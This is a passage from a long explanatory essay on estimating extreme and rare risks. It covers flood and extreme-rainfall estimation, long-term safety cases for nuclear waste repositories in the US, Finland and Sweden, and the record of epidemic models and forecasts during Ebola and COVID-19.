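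Part of that improvement came from the measure of urban growth, which the researchers added after seeing that an earlier version of the full model left 9.4% of stations above the limit. A higher limit only makes an event possible in the model, which is a much weaker result than getting its probability right. Pooling can also mislead if neighbouring places differ in a way the model ignores, as seismologists found with the ergodic assumption.

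Evidence of old floods can extend the record. Estimates of the deaths in a North Sea flood in November 1570 exceed 20,000, according to Embrechts, Hofert and Chavez-Demoulin in *Risk Revealed*. Researchers have also reconstructed eighteenth-century storm surges from paintings, written accounts and shells that the sea left in the dunes. Similar sediments were also a warning of the danger at Fukushima. But a death toll depends on the state of the dikes as well as the height of the water, and the coast has changed since these floods. Anyone who uses such records to estimate how often large floods occur also has to assume that no flood of similar size went unrecorded.

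Simulations can supply far more years of weather than any observational record. van den Brink, Können and colleagues (2004), in *Improving 10^4-year surge level estimates*, used old seasonal forecasts from the European weather centre. Forecasters run their model many times for each coming season, and the runs soon diverge, so most of them describe weather that could have happened but did not. A more recent archive contains over 8,000 years of such simulated weather for any one place.

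The simulated storms have to be realistic, however, and de Valk warns that a model's systematic errors can easily outweigh the benefit of more years. He argues that the simulations are still suitable for estimating the shape, ξ. If every simulated value were 10% too low, the location and scale would also be 10% too low but ξ would be unchanged, so one could take ξ from the model and the location and scale from measurements. This works only if the model's error stays proportional in storms stronger than any that instruments have recorded. More simulated years did not settle the case of the 2021 heatwave either. Zhang and colleagues cite a large set of climate simulations in which heat so far above normal occurred only about once in 100,000 years.

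All these methods must also allow for a changing climate. They usually let the location rise with global temperature or sea level and hold the scale and shape constant. At the imaginary port with ξ = 0, half a metre of sea-level rise would make water above 4.76 metres about five times as likely. Philip and colleagues estimate, with large uncertainties, that heat like that of 2021 would return to the Pacific Northwest every 5 to 10 years if global warming reached 2°C. If warming also strengthens the feedbacks within a heatwave, a curve that only shifts will underestimate the change.

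*The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder, 2023) found that models fitted to short records generally underestimate high return levels, and that this bias has increased in recent decades as the climate has warmed.

### Giving up the maximum possible rain

American engineers have long designed dams and nuclear plants for the flood that the "probable maximum precipitation" would cause, rather than choosing a probability. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defined this as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible at a place. To estimate it, analysts take the largest storms on record and decide which of them could have struck the site. They then scale up the rain to match the dampest air that could occur there. If a storm dropped 500 millimetres from air holding 50 millimetres of water, and the air at the site could hold 65, the estimate would be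 650 millimetres. In mountains, they also correct for the terrain.

The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper limit. Real storms have exceeded some of the estimated maxima. The scaling for moisture lacks a solid scientific basis, and analysts must use judgement to decide where a storm could have struck. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on how far analysts are willing to move a single storm. That storm dropped 780 millimetres of rain, measured with a mason jar, on Smethport, Pennsylvania, in four and a half hours in July 1942.

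The committee proposed redefining the probable maximum as a depth with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded, for a stated period of climate. It put the probabilities for current estimates very roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The country has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing, almost two would fail every year on average, which the committee thought the public would not accept. At 1 in 10 million, one would fail about every 600 years. The committee asked federal and state agencies to agree on which probability to use.

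The report recommends that, in the longer term, NOAA calculate the rainfall from large ensembles of simulations detailed enough to represent individual storms. It projected that this would become feasible within a decade. Small, short thunderstorms are the hardest to simulate, and half of the high-hazard dams have catchments of less than 20 square kilometres, where such storms matter most.

A section of federal law, *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, requires NOAA to produce new estimates within six years of the review, by 2030. In October, the project's leader, Kelly Mahoney (2026), reported in *Project Updates* that the agency had put 40 extreme storms into a public library and expected the first sets of detailed simulations by the middle of 2027. Mahoney did not announce an agreed probability, and NOAA was still drafting plans for the working group that will develop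 the new definition. Some staff had left when their funding ended with the 2026 fiscal year. Mahoney had warned the year before that it was unclear what would replace the money.

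## Showing that buried nuclear waste will stay safe for a million years

Dam owners can strengthen a dam when hydrologists revise their estimates of extreme rain, but nobody plans to maintain a nuclear waste repository once it is full and sealed. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most of it now sits in pools and casks near the surface, which are safe only while somebody maintains them. A deep geological repository is a network of tunnels hundreds of metres down in stable rock, where the fuel should need no further care. On 22 October 2026 Finland granted the first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

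### From a list of hazards to a dose

Designers put several barriers between the waste and the people above. At Onkalo, the Finnish repository, each canister of fuel has an iron core and a copper shell. A layer of bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, surrounds the canister, and more clay fills the tunnels. The canister keeps water away from the fuel. The clay slows the chemicals that could corrode the canister, and if the canister leaks, the clay and rock slow whatever comes out.

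Analysts begin a safety case with a list of "features, events and processes", meaning everything that might affect the repository, from a fracture in the rock to a faulty weld or an ice age. They then drop the entries that are too improbable or make too little difference. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Environmental Protection Agency lets them ignore anything with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening each year, under *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). Seismologists who extended their hazard curves to that probability calculated the implausibly strong shaking described earlier.

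Analysts combine the remaining entries into scenarios, such as one in which everything ages as designed and another in which an earthquake damages the canisters. For each scenario they link models that calculate how much water reaches the canisters, how fast the canisters corrode, how fast the waste dissolves, and how groundwater carries it to a well. They run the linked models many times with different inputs and compare the resulting radiation doses with a legal limit.

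Suppose the barriers delay a leak by 240,000 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so after ten half-lives only about one atom in 1,000 would be left. Iodine-129 has a half-life of about 16 million years, so about 99% of it would remain. Barriers therefore remove some dangers but only postpone others, and the highest dose may come long after the repository closes.

### Ten thousand years or a million

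In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain the only candidate site for burying the country's spent nuclear fuel. The EPA's 2001 standard for the site limited the dose to 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what the average American receives from natural sources. The limit applied to a hypothetical person who lives like today's residents of nearby Amargosa Valley and is among the most exposed. It covered 10,000 years because the EPA thought projections beyond that were too uncertain to compare with a numerical limit.

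But Congress had also required the standard to be consistent with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy had found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years or at any other date. It thought analysts could assess the site for as long as its geology stayed stable, which was about a million years. It also thought some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. Nevada and an environmental group sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off, though it did not find the 15-millirem limit too weak.

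The EPA then proposed to keep the limit at 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years. From then until a million years, it proposed a limit of 350, to be compared with the median of the simulated doses. Most people who commented on the higher limit opposed it, and in 2008 the EPA lowered it to 100 and replaced the median with the mean. The choice between mean and median can decide whether a site passes. If 95 simulations out of 100 give 10 millirem and the other five give 3,000, the median is 10 but the mean is about 160, which is over the limit.

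The EPA justified the looser limit by the growing uncertainty. Greater uncertainty often raises the mean dose, just as it raises a building's expected collapse rate, and so makes the limit harder to meet. Loosening the limit is therefore less at odds than it seems with the practice of weapons designers, who want a wider margin when uncertainty is large. The looser limit, 100 millirem, is also the one that most countries apply to the public today. The EPA put the corresponding risk of fatal cancer at about 1 in 17,000 a year. People living near the site 20,000 years from now would therefore get the protection that regulators consider adequate for the public in general, but less than the rule gives earlier generations there.

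I find the screening rule harder to defend.

The US safety rule for the proposed Yucca Mountain repository lets analysts leave out anything that would not matter in the first 10,000 years, but requires them to include earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and general corrosion after that. Any other process too slow to matter in the first 10,000 years would be missing from the assessment of the remaining 99% of the million years.

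Nobody has found out whether Yucca Mountain meets the standard. The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in June 2008, the Obama administration abandoned the project two years later, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission never made a final decision. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

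### Salt rooms that closed too fast

The country does have a working repository for a different kind of waste. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, about 650 metres down in a New Mexico salt bed, takes tools, clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium from weapons work. The EPA certified in May 1998 that the plant met the agency's 10,000-year rules, and the first waste arrived in March 1999.

Salt under pressure creeps, or flows very slowly. Over a few decades it should close around the drums and seal them in. To check how fast, researchers measured the closure of Room D, a test tunnel 93 metres long and 5.5 metres high and wide, from its excavation in 1984. The first published simulation underestimated how much the gap between floor and ceiling had shrunk, by a factor of 8.4 after 50 days and 4.6 after 500. Early predictions for the plant's tunnels were generally three to six times too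 low, according to the National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996).

By 1989 a team led by Darrell Munson had brought the calculated vertical closure to within about 2% of the measurements. Reedlunn (2016), in *Reinvestigation into Closure Predictions of Room D*, examined how they had done it. One of the team's six changes was a different formula for the stress that drives creep. The two formulas differ by at most 15.5%, but the creep rate rises with roughly the fifth power of stress, so this change alone could double the rate (1.155⁵ ≈ 2.05). Laboratory tests on salt from another site supported the new formula.

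Other changes had weaker support. The team halved the friction between layers, which they called "a free parameter". They also reclassified nearly all the surrounding salt as a clay-bearing kind that creeps faster, based on how drill cores looked, without testing what the cores contained. They left out thin layers of stiffer rock as unimportant, although later simulations showed that those layers reduce the closure by about 20%.

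The adjusted model later matched several other rooms and a shaft very well. These matches are better evidence than the fit to Room D, but they came from the same salt bed, so the same errors could have cancelled out there too. When Reedlunn recalibrated the model with new laboratory tests on the plant's own salt, without adjusting it to fit Room D, the predicted vertical closure was again too small, by a factor of 3.1.

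*A reinvestigation into Munson's model for room closure in bedded rock salt* (2022) added the creep at low stresses that newer experiments had revealed and changed the stress formula again. Averaged over three room experiments, the calculated closure rates were too high by a factor of 1.15 horizontally and too low by a factor of 1.08 vertically. The researchers already knew the measurements, but more of the model is now based on laboratory experiments.

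When the EPA certified the plant, the simulations of its waste rooms used Munson's version. The error probably did little harm, since salt that closes sooner also seals the waste sooner, and a few decades hardly matter in 10,000 years. But the designers were lucky that the error was on the safe side, because they had not planned it that way.

### The wrong cat litter

The plant's first release of radioactive material came on 14 February 2014, when a drum burst underground and contaminated 21 people with low levels of radioactivity, according to the Department of Energy's *Investigation of Incident at Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2015). Creep did not cause the burst. The drum came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where workers mixed nitrate salts with cat litter to soak up liquid. A change in procedure had replaced the original mineral litter with one made from wheat.

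Nitrates supply oxygen and wheat is a fuel. Their reaction gave off heat, which sped it up until the drum burst. World Nuclear News' *Procedural errors led to WIPP release, say investigators* dates the packing of the drum to 4 December 2013, 72 days before it burst. Workers had been using the wheat litter since October 2012, so they had made the same mistake with many drums.

The plant stopped taking waste for almost three years but remained in compliance with EPA regulations, according to the agency's *2014 Radiological Event at the WIPP*. The accident did not refute the long-term models, because it happened in an open repository and the 10,000-year calculation describes a closed one. It did show that a safety case depends on the waste packed at another site matching its description.

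### Copper canisters in Finland and Sweden

Onkalo's operator, Posiva, got its construction licence in 2015 and applied in December 2021 to operate the repository. The Finnish regulator, STUK, was due to give its opinion by the end of 2023, but the government extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reported that, during the review, STUK had found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects still needed analysis. Posiva had to redo some of its material.

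STUK approved the repository on 4 August 2026, after the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium, to be buried in about 3,300 canisters some 430 metres down. Posiva drilled the first hole for a fuel canister in August, but it must wait for STUK's final inspection before burying any fuel. Posiva has given no detailed schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), but Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027.

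Finland uses a method that the Swedish waste company SKB developed for its own repository, now under construction at Forsmark. Both repositories rely on a copper shell about 5 centimetres thick. Standard chemistry implies that copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water, and deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen. SKB therefore expected the main long-term threat to the copper to be sulphide, which some microbes produce.

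In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist in Stockholm, reported that copper corroded in pure, oxygen-free water and gave off hydrogen. He and Peter Szakálos later published more experiments and argued that the canisters might fail much too early. Other laboratories that tried to reproduce the effect mostly found either no sustained corrosion or traces of hydrogen that they could explain in other ways. SKB argued that even if copper did react this way, hydrogen would build up in the surrounding clay and nearly stop the reaction.

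Experiments can hardly settle this directly because the relevant corrosion rates are so small. A copper shell five centimetres thick would last a million years if it corroded evenly at 0.05 micrometres a year, and 100,000 years at 0.5. After 20 years, it would have lost 1 micrometre at the slower rate and 10 at the faster. Oxygen trapped during burial can cause a similar amount of corrosion at the start, so the later rate cannot be calculated from the total loss alone. When SKB dug up copper that had spent about 20 years in heated clay, it attributed the damage mainly to trapped oxygen, but critics disagreed. Uneven corrosion is also a concern because a deep pit can pierce a shell that has lost little metal overall.

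In January 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the Forsmark repository unless SKB could show that the canisters would last. The court listed several unresolved forms of copper damage, including pitting. On the same day the radiation safety regulator recommended approval. Both had seen much the same evidence, but the court wanted the doubts about copper resolved before approval, while the regulator would let SKB resolve the remaining questions in later licensing steps. SKB submitted more evidence, the government approved the repository in January 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

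If the critics are right, the error affects every canister in both countries, like the flaw shared by all the devices in the stockpile example. Finland's licence leaves some room for correction because Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety justification within ten years. At its planned maximum of 60 canisters a year, it would have buried 600 by then, under a fifth of the total. However, ten years is a short time to notice slow corrosion.

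### What old ore and old metal can show

Natural analogues provide evidence over much longer periods. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained slightly too little uranium-235, the kind that fissions most easily. About two billion years ago, when it made up more than 3% of natural uranium, water seeping into the rich ore had allowed chain reactions to start. These natural reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years and produced the same kinds of waste as a nuclear power station. Most of the plutonium and many of the other products stayed where they formed until they decayed, but much of the iodine, caesium and strontium escaped.

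The Cigar Lake uranium deposit in Canada is over a billion years old and lies at about the same depth as Onkalo. Groundwater flows through the sandstone around it, yet a shell of clay and the local chemistry have held the uranium in place so well that geologists find no radioactive trace of it at the surface.

Buried metal objects resemble the canisters more closely. A bronze cannon from the Swedish warship *Kronan*, which sank in 1676, lay in clay on the Baltic seabed for three centuries. Researchers estimated that it had corroded by about 0.15 micrometres a year, a rate at which 5 centimetres of metal would last some 330,000 years. At Inchtuthil in Scotland, Roman soldiers buried hundreds of thousands of iron nails. The outer nails used up the oxygen as they rusted into a crust, which kept many of the inner ones in good condition.

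These cases show that ore and metal can last under certain conditions, but not how often they do. If a thousand ore bodies like Cigar Lake had formed and groundwater had dissolved 990 of them, geologists would still find the other ten, just as museums display the cannon that lasted. No analogue matches a repository exactly, either. Cigar Lake, for example, has no copper canisters, and its ore gives off far less heat than fresh waste.

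Sites where containment partly failed are more informative. At Oklo, the plutonium stayed and the iodine left, and a model has to explain both. At some analogue sites, researchers have also tested the chemistry out of sample by asking modellers to predict the trace elements in the groundwater before seeing the measurements. The EPA mentions natural analogues among the evidence that can support a safety case when calculated doses become too uncertain.

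### Can anyone validate a groundwater model?

Two years before Oreskes and colleagues criticised validation, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) argued in *Ground-water models cannot be validated* that modellers can test and refute groundwater models but never validate them. One of their examples was the New Mexico salt. Like Oreskes and colleagues, they pointed out that different models can fit the same data. This has since happened with Room D, where Munson's model and the 2022 version both match the room's closure using different physics.

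Ghislain de Marsily and colleagues replied the same year that groundwater models rest on two principles that nobody seriously disputes: water does not appear or vanish, and its flow is proportional to the slope of the water pressure and to the conductivity of the rock (Darcy's law). The conductivity and layout of the rock remain uncertain, but tests against unseen data can increase confidence in how they are modelled.

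The time groundwater takes to travel depends heavily on the properties of the rock. Under Darcy's law, water moves through rock at a speed *v* = *Ki*/*n*, where *K* is the conductivity, *i* the hydraulic gradient and *n* the share of the rock that consists of connected pores. With *K* = 10⁻⁸ metres per second and both *i* and *n* equal to 0.01, water travels about 0.3 metres a year and takes 16,000 years to cover 5 kilometres. If an undetected fracture zone conducts water a hundred times better, the journey takes 160 years, even though Darcy's law still holds.

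Bredehoeft later tried to estimate how often such surprises occur. *The conceptualization model problem* reports, from limited data, that new findings overturned the basic picture of the site in 20–30% of model analyses. Such a surprise may have occurred at Yucca Mountain in the 1990s, when scientists reported chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the planned repository. If they were right, some water had reached that depth in about 50 years. A later study failed to confirm the result.

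The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reasonable expectation* defines the standard of proof for Yucca Mountain as "less than absolute proof" and describes absolute proof as impossible for disposal. Regulators do not claim that the models are true. The applicant may not leave out an important factor just because it is hard to measure, and must consider the full range of defensible values instead of only the extremes. The commissioners judge the whole record, including the assumptions behind the calculated dose.

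This answers the logical objection, but not the objection based on past surprises. A repository could still be safe if scientists misunderstood its groundwater, because other barriers would remain. But groundwater chemistry affects the canister, the clay and the movement of the waste, so one mistake about it could undermine the predictions for all three.

Andréassian's *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models* (2023) suggests judging a model's predictions separately from its explanation of the system. Munson's model predicted well for years even though its explanation was partly wrong. Such a model may be good enough for deciding when a tunnel roof needs attention. But people can check a repository model's predictions only over decades, so confidence in its predictions for the next 10,000 years has to come mostly from its explanation.

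### People who drill into the waste

Physics cannot predict whether somebody will drill into a repository. The National Academy found no scientific basis for forecasting human behaviour thousands of years ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*.

The EPA therefore requires analysts to assess a single accident at Yucca Mountain, in which somebody drilling for water with today's methods goes through a waste container without noticing and continues down to the groundwater. Analysts estimate the earliest date at which a container would be weak enough to drill through unnoticed, then calculate the dose to people nearby. The limits are again 15 and 100 millirem. The result shows how well the repository would withstand one such hole, but doesn't account for how likely the drilling is.

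The New Mexico plant lies among oil and gas fields, so analysts there must assume more than one hole. They must assume that for most of the next 10,000 years, people will drill at the region's average rate over the past century. That rate has risen since the plant opened because oil companies have drilled many more wells. The damage also depends on what is left in an abandoned hole. The National Research Council estimated that creeping salt would close an empty hole in 100 to 200 years, but would take 3,700 to 7,400 years to close one full of brine, which pushes back against the salt.

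Warnings might keep drillers away for a time, but the oldest writing that anyone can still read is only about 5,000 years old. In the early 1990s, American expert panels proposed huge earthworks and messages in several languages for the New Mexico site, although a monument can also attract people who want to know what is under it. In Finland, Posiva must preserve the essential records for the state, which will take over responsibility for the fuel after the repository closes in the 2120s.

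## Modelling pandemics before and while they happen

Human behaviour determines how many people fall ill in an epidemic, whereas it affects a waste repository only if somebody drills into it. A frightening epidemic prediction can also change how people behave. Epidemiologists are not allowed to release a new virus to see how far it spreads, so they have to predict from early case counts, past outbreaks and models of how people meet.

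### How an epidemic grows and runs out

The basic epidemic model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered. If *s* and *i* are the shares who are susceptible and infectious, then

d*i*/d*t* = β*si* − γ*i*

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. They stay infectious for 1/γ days on average, so each of the first cases infects β/γ others. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, *R*₀. Cases rise while *R*₀*s* is above 1. If *R*₀ is 2.4, cases start to fall once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of people have caught the virus.

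Many people are infectious at that moment and go on to infect others, so the final share is higher. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives it from the chance of escaping infection. Suppose a share *A* of a population of *N* eventually catches the virus. These *AN* people pass it on *R*₀*AN* times in total, sometimes to people who have already had it, so each member of the population receives it *R*₀*A* times on average. If everyone mixes evenly, the chance of never receiving it is *e*^(−*R*₀*A*). That is also the share who escape, so

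*A* = 1 − *e*^(−*R*₀*A*)

For *R*₀ = 2.4, setting *A* = 1 on the right-hand side gives 0.909. Putting 0.909 back in gives 0.887, doing so again gives 0.881, and the values settle at the solution, about 0.88.

| *R*₀ | Share infected when cases peak | Share eventually infected | New cases in the tenth generation, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 80% | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 88% | 6,300 |
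| 2.6 | 62% | 90% | 14,100 |

The final share of people infected changes little over this range of *R*₀, but early growth changes enormously. With 6.5 days between generations, the tenth generation of infections arrives after about nine weeks. Predicting how many hospital beds will be needed that week is therefore much harder than predicting how far the virus would eventually spread if nobody changed their behaviour.

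### Why Report 9 gave 81%

In *Report 9*, published on 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London used the same range of *R*₀ for COVID-19. At an *R*₀ of 2.4, they predicted that 81% of people in Great Britain and the United States would catch the virus, compared with 88% if people mixed evenly.

The most likely reason is that people in their simulation did not mix evenly. About a third of transmission was within households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community. A man who catches the virus at work may expose a wife who has already caught it from their child, so the virus soon runs out of new people to infect within such groups. *An epidemic model with short-lived mixing groups* proves a related result for people who meet in temporary groups: for a given *R*₀, the epidemic is never larger than under even mixing. The formula above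 gives 81% for an *R*₀ of about 2.05, so the grouping reduced the final share infected as much as lowering *R*₀ from 2.4 to 2.05 would have.

Ferguson and colleagues also modelled some people as more infectious than others, but this alone can't explain the gap. In an evenly mixed population, the final share of people infected depends on the average number of people each case infects, not on how much that number varies.

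The simulation was originally a model of pandemic influenza. The researchers doubled the contact rate in schools, for example, to match how many children had caught influenza in past pandemics. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* (2025) describes such reuse as a way to fill gaps in knowledge about a disease with no history in humans. Reusing the model also meant extrapolating from one virus to another.

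### Half a million deaths if nobody reacted

A forecast predicts what will happen, whereas a scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions. Report 9's best-known figures, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, come from a scenario with no control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely.

They gave those totals without a range, although their inputs were uncertain. Raising *R*₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 raised the British total from 410,000 to 550,000. They estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. Scaling the British deaths in proportion to that interval gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000.

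Britain went into lockdown a week later, so nobody could observe the epidemic that the scenario described. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than a million Americans had died by 2022. But by then people had changed their behaviour, vaccines had arrived and the virus had changed, so that toll cannot be used to test the projection of 2.2 million. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files in *CovidSim Report 9* that let others reproduce the report's results tables, which helps to verify the code but not to validate the model against a real epidemic.

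Another part of Report 9 is easier to compare with events. The report simulated a policy in which the government isolated cases, quarantined their households, closed schools and had everyone keep their distance, switching the last two measures on and off as intensive care filled and emptied. At an *R*₀ of 2.4, the simulation gave 8,700 to 39,000 British deaths over two years. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports 45,130 deaths in England alone by 1 June 2020.

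The scenario was probably too optimistic, although the comparison is imperfect because the real measures differed from the simulated ones. One reason may be that the virus spread faster than Ferguson and colleagues assumed. The study of lockdown timing estimated that introducing measures a week earlier would have reduced deaths up to 1 June by a factor of 3.9, to about 12,000. A week's delay multiplies cases by only 2.6 at the five-day doubling time that Report 9 used for the start of the epidemic.

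The factor of 3.9 also comes from a model, as do most answers to "what if" questions about the past. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* (2025) simulated 74 countries as if schools had stayed open. Its median estimates of the effect of closures on COVID-19 deaths range from a 73% reduction in Thailand to a 7% increase in the United Kingdom. These estimates cannot be checked directly, because no one can observe what would have happened in the same countries with schools open.

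### The 1.4 million Ebola cases

In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. They thought officials were recording only one case in 2.5, and correcting for this raised the projection to 1.4 million. They estimated the correction by comparing the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use with experts' estimates of the number in use.

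Their spreadsheet model also shows why they thought the epidemic could be stopped. In the model, a patient at home without effective isolation infected 0.3 people a day for six days, or 1.8 in total. A patient in a treatment unit infected 0.12, and one isolated in the community 0.18. In Liberia in late August, 82% of patients were at home without effective isolation, 10% were in treatment units and 8% were isolated in the community. Each case therefore led to 0.82 × 1.8 + 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18, or about 1.5 new cases. If 25% were in treatment units and 45% were isolated in the community, the number would fall to 0.65, and the epidemic would shrink about as fast as it had grown.

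Meltzer and colleagues checked the model against cases reported about two weeks after their last data, and it was within 9% in both countries. Two weeks is less than one doubling time, while the projection to January covered several. They estimated that cases in Liberia doubled every 15 to 20 days. Over the 112 days from the end of September to 20 January, cases would grow more than three times as much at the faster rate as at the slower one. They warned that it might be better to limit projections to about three months, and that the high figures would become very unlikely as help arrived.

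CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* compares the projections with cases reported by 27 December 2014. Liberia had reported 8,012 cases, compared with a projected 226,000. Its weekly cases had peaked in mid-September, before the projection could have done much to reduce them. People had apparently begun to change their behaviour, or the response had begun to work, while the modellers were still fitting the earlier trend.

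In Sierra Leone, the model projected 7,600 cases and officials reported 9,409. Part of the excess probably came from better reporting, since CDC had meanwhile reduced its correction factor for underreporting from 2.5 to 2.0. After correction, the projection is 19,000 cases and the reported total is about 18,800. The same model, with the same assumption that nothing would change, was therefore nearly right in Sierra Leone but wrong by a factor of 28 in neighbouring Liberia. The early counts showed that cases were growing faster in Liberia, but not that the growth there would soon stop.

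The reproduction number alone does not predict how many people an outbreak will infect. *Beyond R0* points out that Ebola in 2014 had an *R*₀ similar to that of the 1918 influenza but infected about a thousandth as many people. Medicine and behaviour had changed since 1918, and most people with Ebola infected nobody while a few infected more than ten.

### The case that forecasting failed

By June 2020, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) had documented large overestimates. New York's governor had cited projections that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. The paper blamed poor data, the assumption that people mix evenly, the exponential growth of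 small errors, and a tendency to publicise extreme forecasts.

Modellers can answer that a worst case did not occur because people acted to prevent it. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* says that predictions, behaviour and epidemics "co-evolve", so a dire projection can reduce the number of cases. This defence is reasonable for Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths but weaker for the Georgia model, because Georgia did reopen. It also makes a projection hard to refute, since modellers can credit any shortfall in deaths to the response.

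The defence depends on how much the measures helped. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that evidence from American cities in 1918 suggested measures reduced deaths by only 10–20%, while Report 9 assumed they could cut deaths about 25-fold, from 510,000 to 20,000. England's death toll suggests Ioannidis and colleagues were right to doubt such a large effect. But that error made Report 9 too optimistic about the strategy it recommended, whereas they had complained that it exaggerated.

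Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, criticised the forecasts for another reason. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), he objects to basing decisions on any single predicted number because of how epidemic deaths are distributed. He and Pasquale Cirillo had found that deaths in 72 major epidemics follow a heavy-tailed distribution, like the flood curves with a positive shape parameter. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that these were the most noticed outbreaks in history, and that countless small ones had left no record. Their objection affects estimates of how often a new outbreak becomes a catastrophe, but not how large the catastrophes are.

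Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner also worked with Chin, Samia and colleagues on *A case study in model failure*, which examined four models of deaths and intensive care in New York. Buckee and Johansson (2020) replied in *Individual model forecasts can be misleading, but together they are useful*, and accepted much of the paper. Even after revision, one prominent model's 95% ranges contained only 53% of reported death counts. Some forecasts even became more certain further into the future. Buckee and Johansson argued that no government should rely on a single model, and that combining several gives more dependable forecasts.

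### Testing the combined forecast

That advice could be tested on the rest of the pandemic. In April 2020, the CDC and a University of Massachusetts laboratory had set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcome. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, to October 2021, in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. The models predicted weekly deaths in US states and territories one to four weeks ahead.

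The score rewards narrow ranges but penalises misses, and lower scores are better. For a 95% range, it is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. If 130 people die, a range of 80 to 120 scores 40 + 40 × 10 = 440, while a range of 60 to 140 scores 80. Cramer and colleagues combined such scores for ranges of several widths and compared them with those of a baseline that predicted deaths would stay at the previous week's level.

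The combined forecast, or ensemble, had 39% less error than the baseline. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline. Two came close to the ensemble, with 37% and 36% less error than the baseline, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which two would do so. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Combining models cancels part of the error when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

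As with climate models, combining the models does not remove an error that most of them share. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. Over the whole period, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes, but in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, they contained less than 80%. Three models' 95% ranges contained fewer than 35% of outcomes overall.

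Accuracy also fell the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that predicted 20 weeks ahead for every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mostly because they did not allow enough for new waves.

Deaths are relatively easy to forecast because they follow infections by several weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Ensembles again did best, but 95% ranges contained fewer than half of the outcomes when hospitals most needed a warning, while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

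*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* is more damning, finding that about two-thirds of the models predicted cases less accurately than assuming no change, and that ensembles were no better than other approaches. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measure, the average percentage error of a single predicted number. This measure penalises overestimates more heavily, because an underestimate can't be more than 100% wrong, and it doesn't reward a forecast for stating its uncertainty accurately.

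### Scoring the scenarios that came close

The Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, made projections 12 to 52 weeks ahead. In most rounds its organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and set a low and a high value for each. Four to nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each of the four combinations.

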